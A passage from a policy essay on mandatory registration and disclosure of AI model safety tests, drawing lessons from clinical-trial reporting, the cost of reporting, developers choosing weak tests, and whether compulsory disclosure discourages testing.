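Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for other differences. The odds for sponsors with the most registered trials were nearly 12 times those for sponsors with the fewest. This is encouraging for AI, where a few large companies do most of the important testing. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported. Deliberate withholding could explain this, although the study did not examine whether the missing results were unfavourable.

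On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose trials, over 3,000 in all, appeared to lack required results. Its review found that 29.6% of the trials past their deadline had none, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Report Clinical Trial Results* (2026). This suggests some progress since 2019, but the law firm King & Spalding (2026) notes that the agency didn't disclose the period it examined, so this figure may not be comparable with the earlier one.

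Enforcement remains weak. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, an article from another law firm, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. The March letters also asked for voluntary compliance.

Sponsors don't always register trials on time either. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that only 64% of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 were registered before they began. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law also exempted most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024, including early drug trials and observational studies.

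Even so, the registry lets outsiders count the missing results, name the sponsors responsible and compare a published article with the official entry, none of which anyone can yet do for AI. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, made this comparison for large, late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases, though some may have been trivial.

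Experience in medicine suggests that a register of AI tests would be worth having even if companies often broke its rules, but would work much better if someone enforced them. Enforcement should be easier than in medicine because a regulator would watch perhaps a dozen developers instead of thousands of sponsors. Deciding which tests to include would be harder, since a developer can invent and run a new test in a day.

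### Cost and deliberately weak tests

McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit STREAM to information that a developer running rigorous tests would already have, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. This matters because a common objection to reporting rules is that they take up scarce staff time. Dhar and colleagues also warn against requiring tests that need too much computing power. Publishing a count or a hash takes almost no work, whereas METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks to independently assess the pace of research at one company. Outsiders could therefore check every developer's list of tests but examine only a sample of the results in depth.

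A more serious problem is that a developer could register weak tests, publish every result and still tell readers little. It might give the model very little computing power, or add 80 easy quizzes to 20 serious tests so that three alarming results make up 3% of the total instead of 15%. Even with complete reporting, readers would not know how often the tests miss a dangerous model.

If developers state in advance which results would change the verdict, adding extra tests to a report has no effect unless those tests count towards the decision. Evaluators can also give the same test to a model already known to have the ability being tested. If that model fails too, the test is too weak to be reassuring. Letting outside experts choose some of the registered tests would make it even harder for a developer to pick only those it expects to give reassuring results.

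### Does compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that forcing companies to reveal what they know helps consumers. But it can also make companies less willing to test for risks, because a company that must disclose bad results has more to lose by running a test.

In the safety-score example, suppose readers assume that a silent developer has not tested its model, so they give it the average score of 0.5. If the developer tests the model and may hide the result, half the time it gets a score above 0.5 and publishes it. These published scores average 0.75. The other half of the time it stays silent and keeps its 0.5. Testing therefore improves its reputation by 0.125 on average. If it must publish every result, it gains an average of 0.25 half the time and loses an average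 of 0.25 the other half. The average gain is zero, so a developer that cares only about its reputation won't pay for the test.

Disclosure rules no longer discourage voluntary testing if readers or regulators treat an untested model with suspicion. If they give it a score of 0.2, a developer gains 0.3 on average by testing and publishing, even though it can't hide a bad result. A law can also make testing compulsory, as drug regulators do by refusing to approve a drug without trials. Because those trials are compulsory, we can't tell from the record of trial registration whether disclosure rules discourage voluntary testing.

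Polinsky and Shavell also find that the type of rule makes no difference if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careful. This finding is less useful for AI, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay. But developers who stopped testing would lose information they need for other purposes, such as deciding which safeguards a model needs.

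The objection that reporting rules discourage testing is much stronger against a duty to publish every informal experiment than against a duty to run and publish a fixed set of tests before each release. Researchers looking for new dangers should be free to try a strange idea without writing a public report about it, and some would probably try fewer if they had to. For informal experiments, a developer could publish only how many it ran in each broad area, so that readers would know how many they had not seen, and let an independent evaluator see any that were alarming. That might still discourage a few tests, but far fewer than full publication would.
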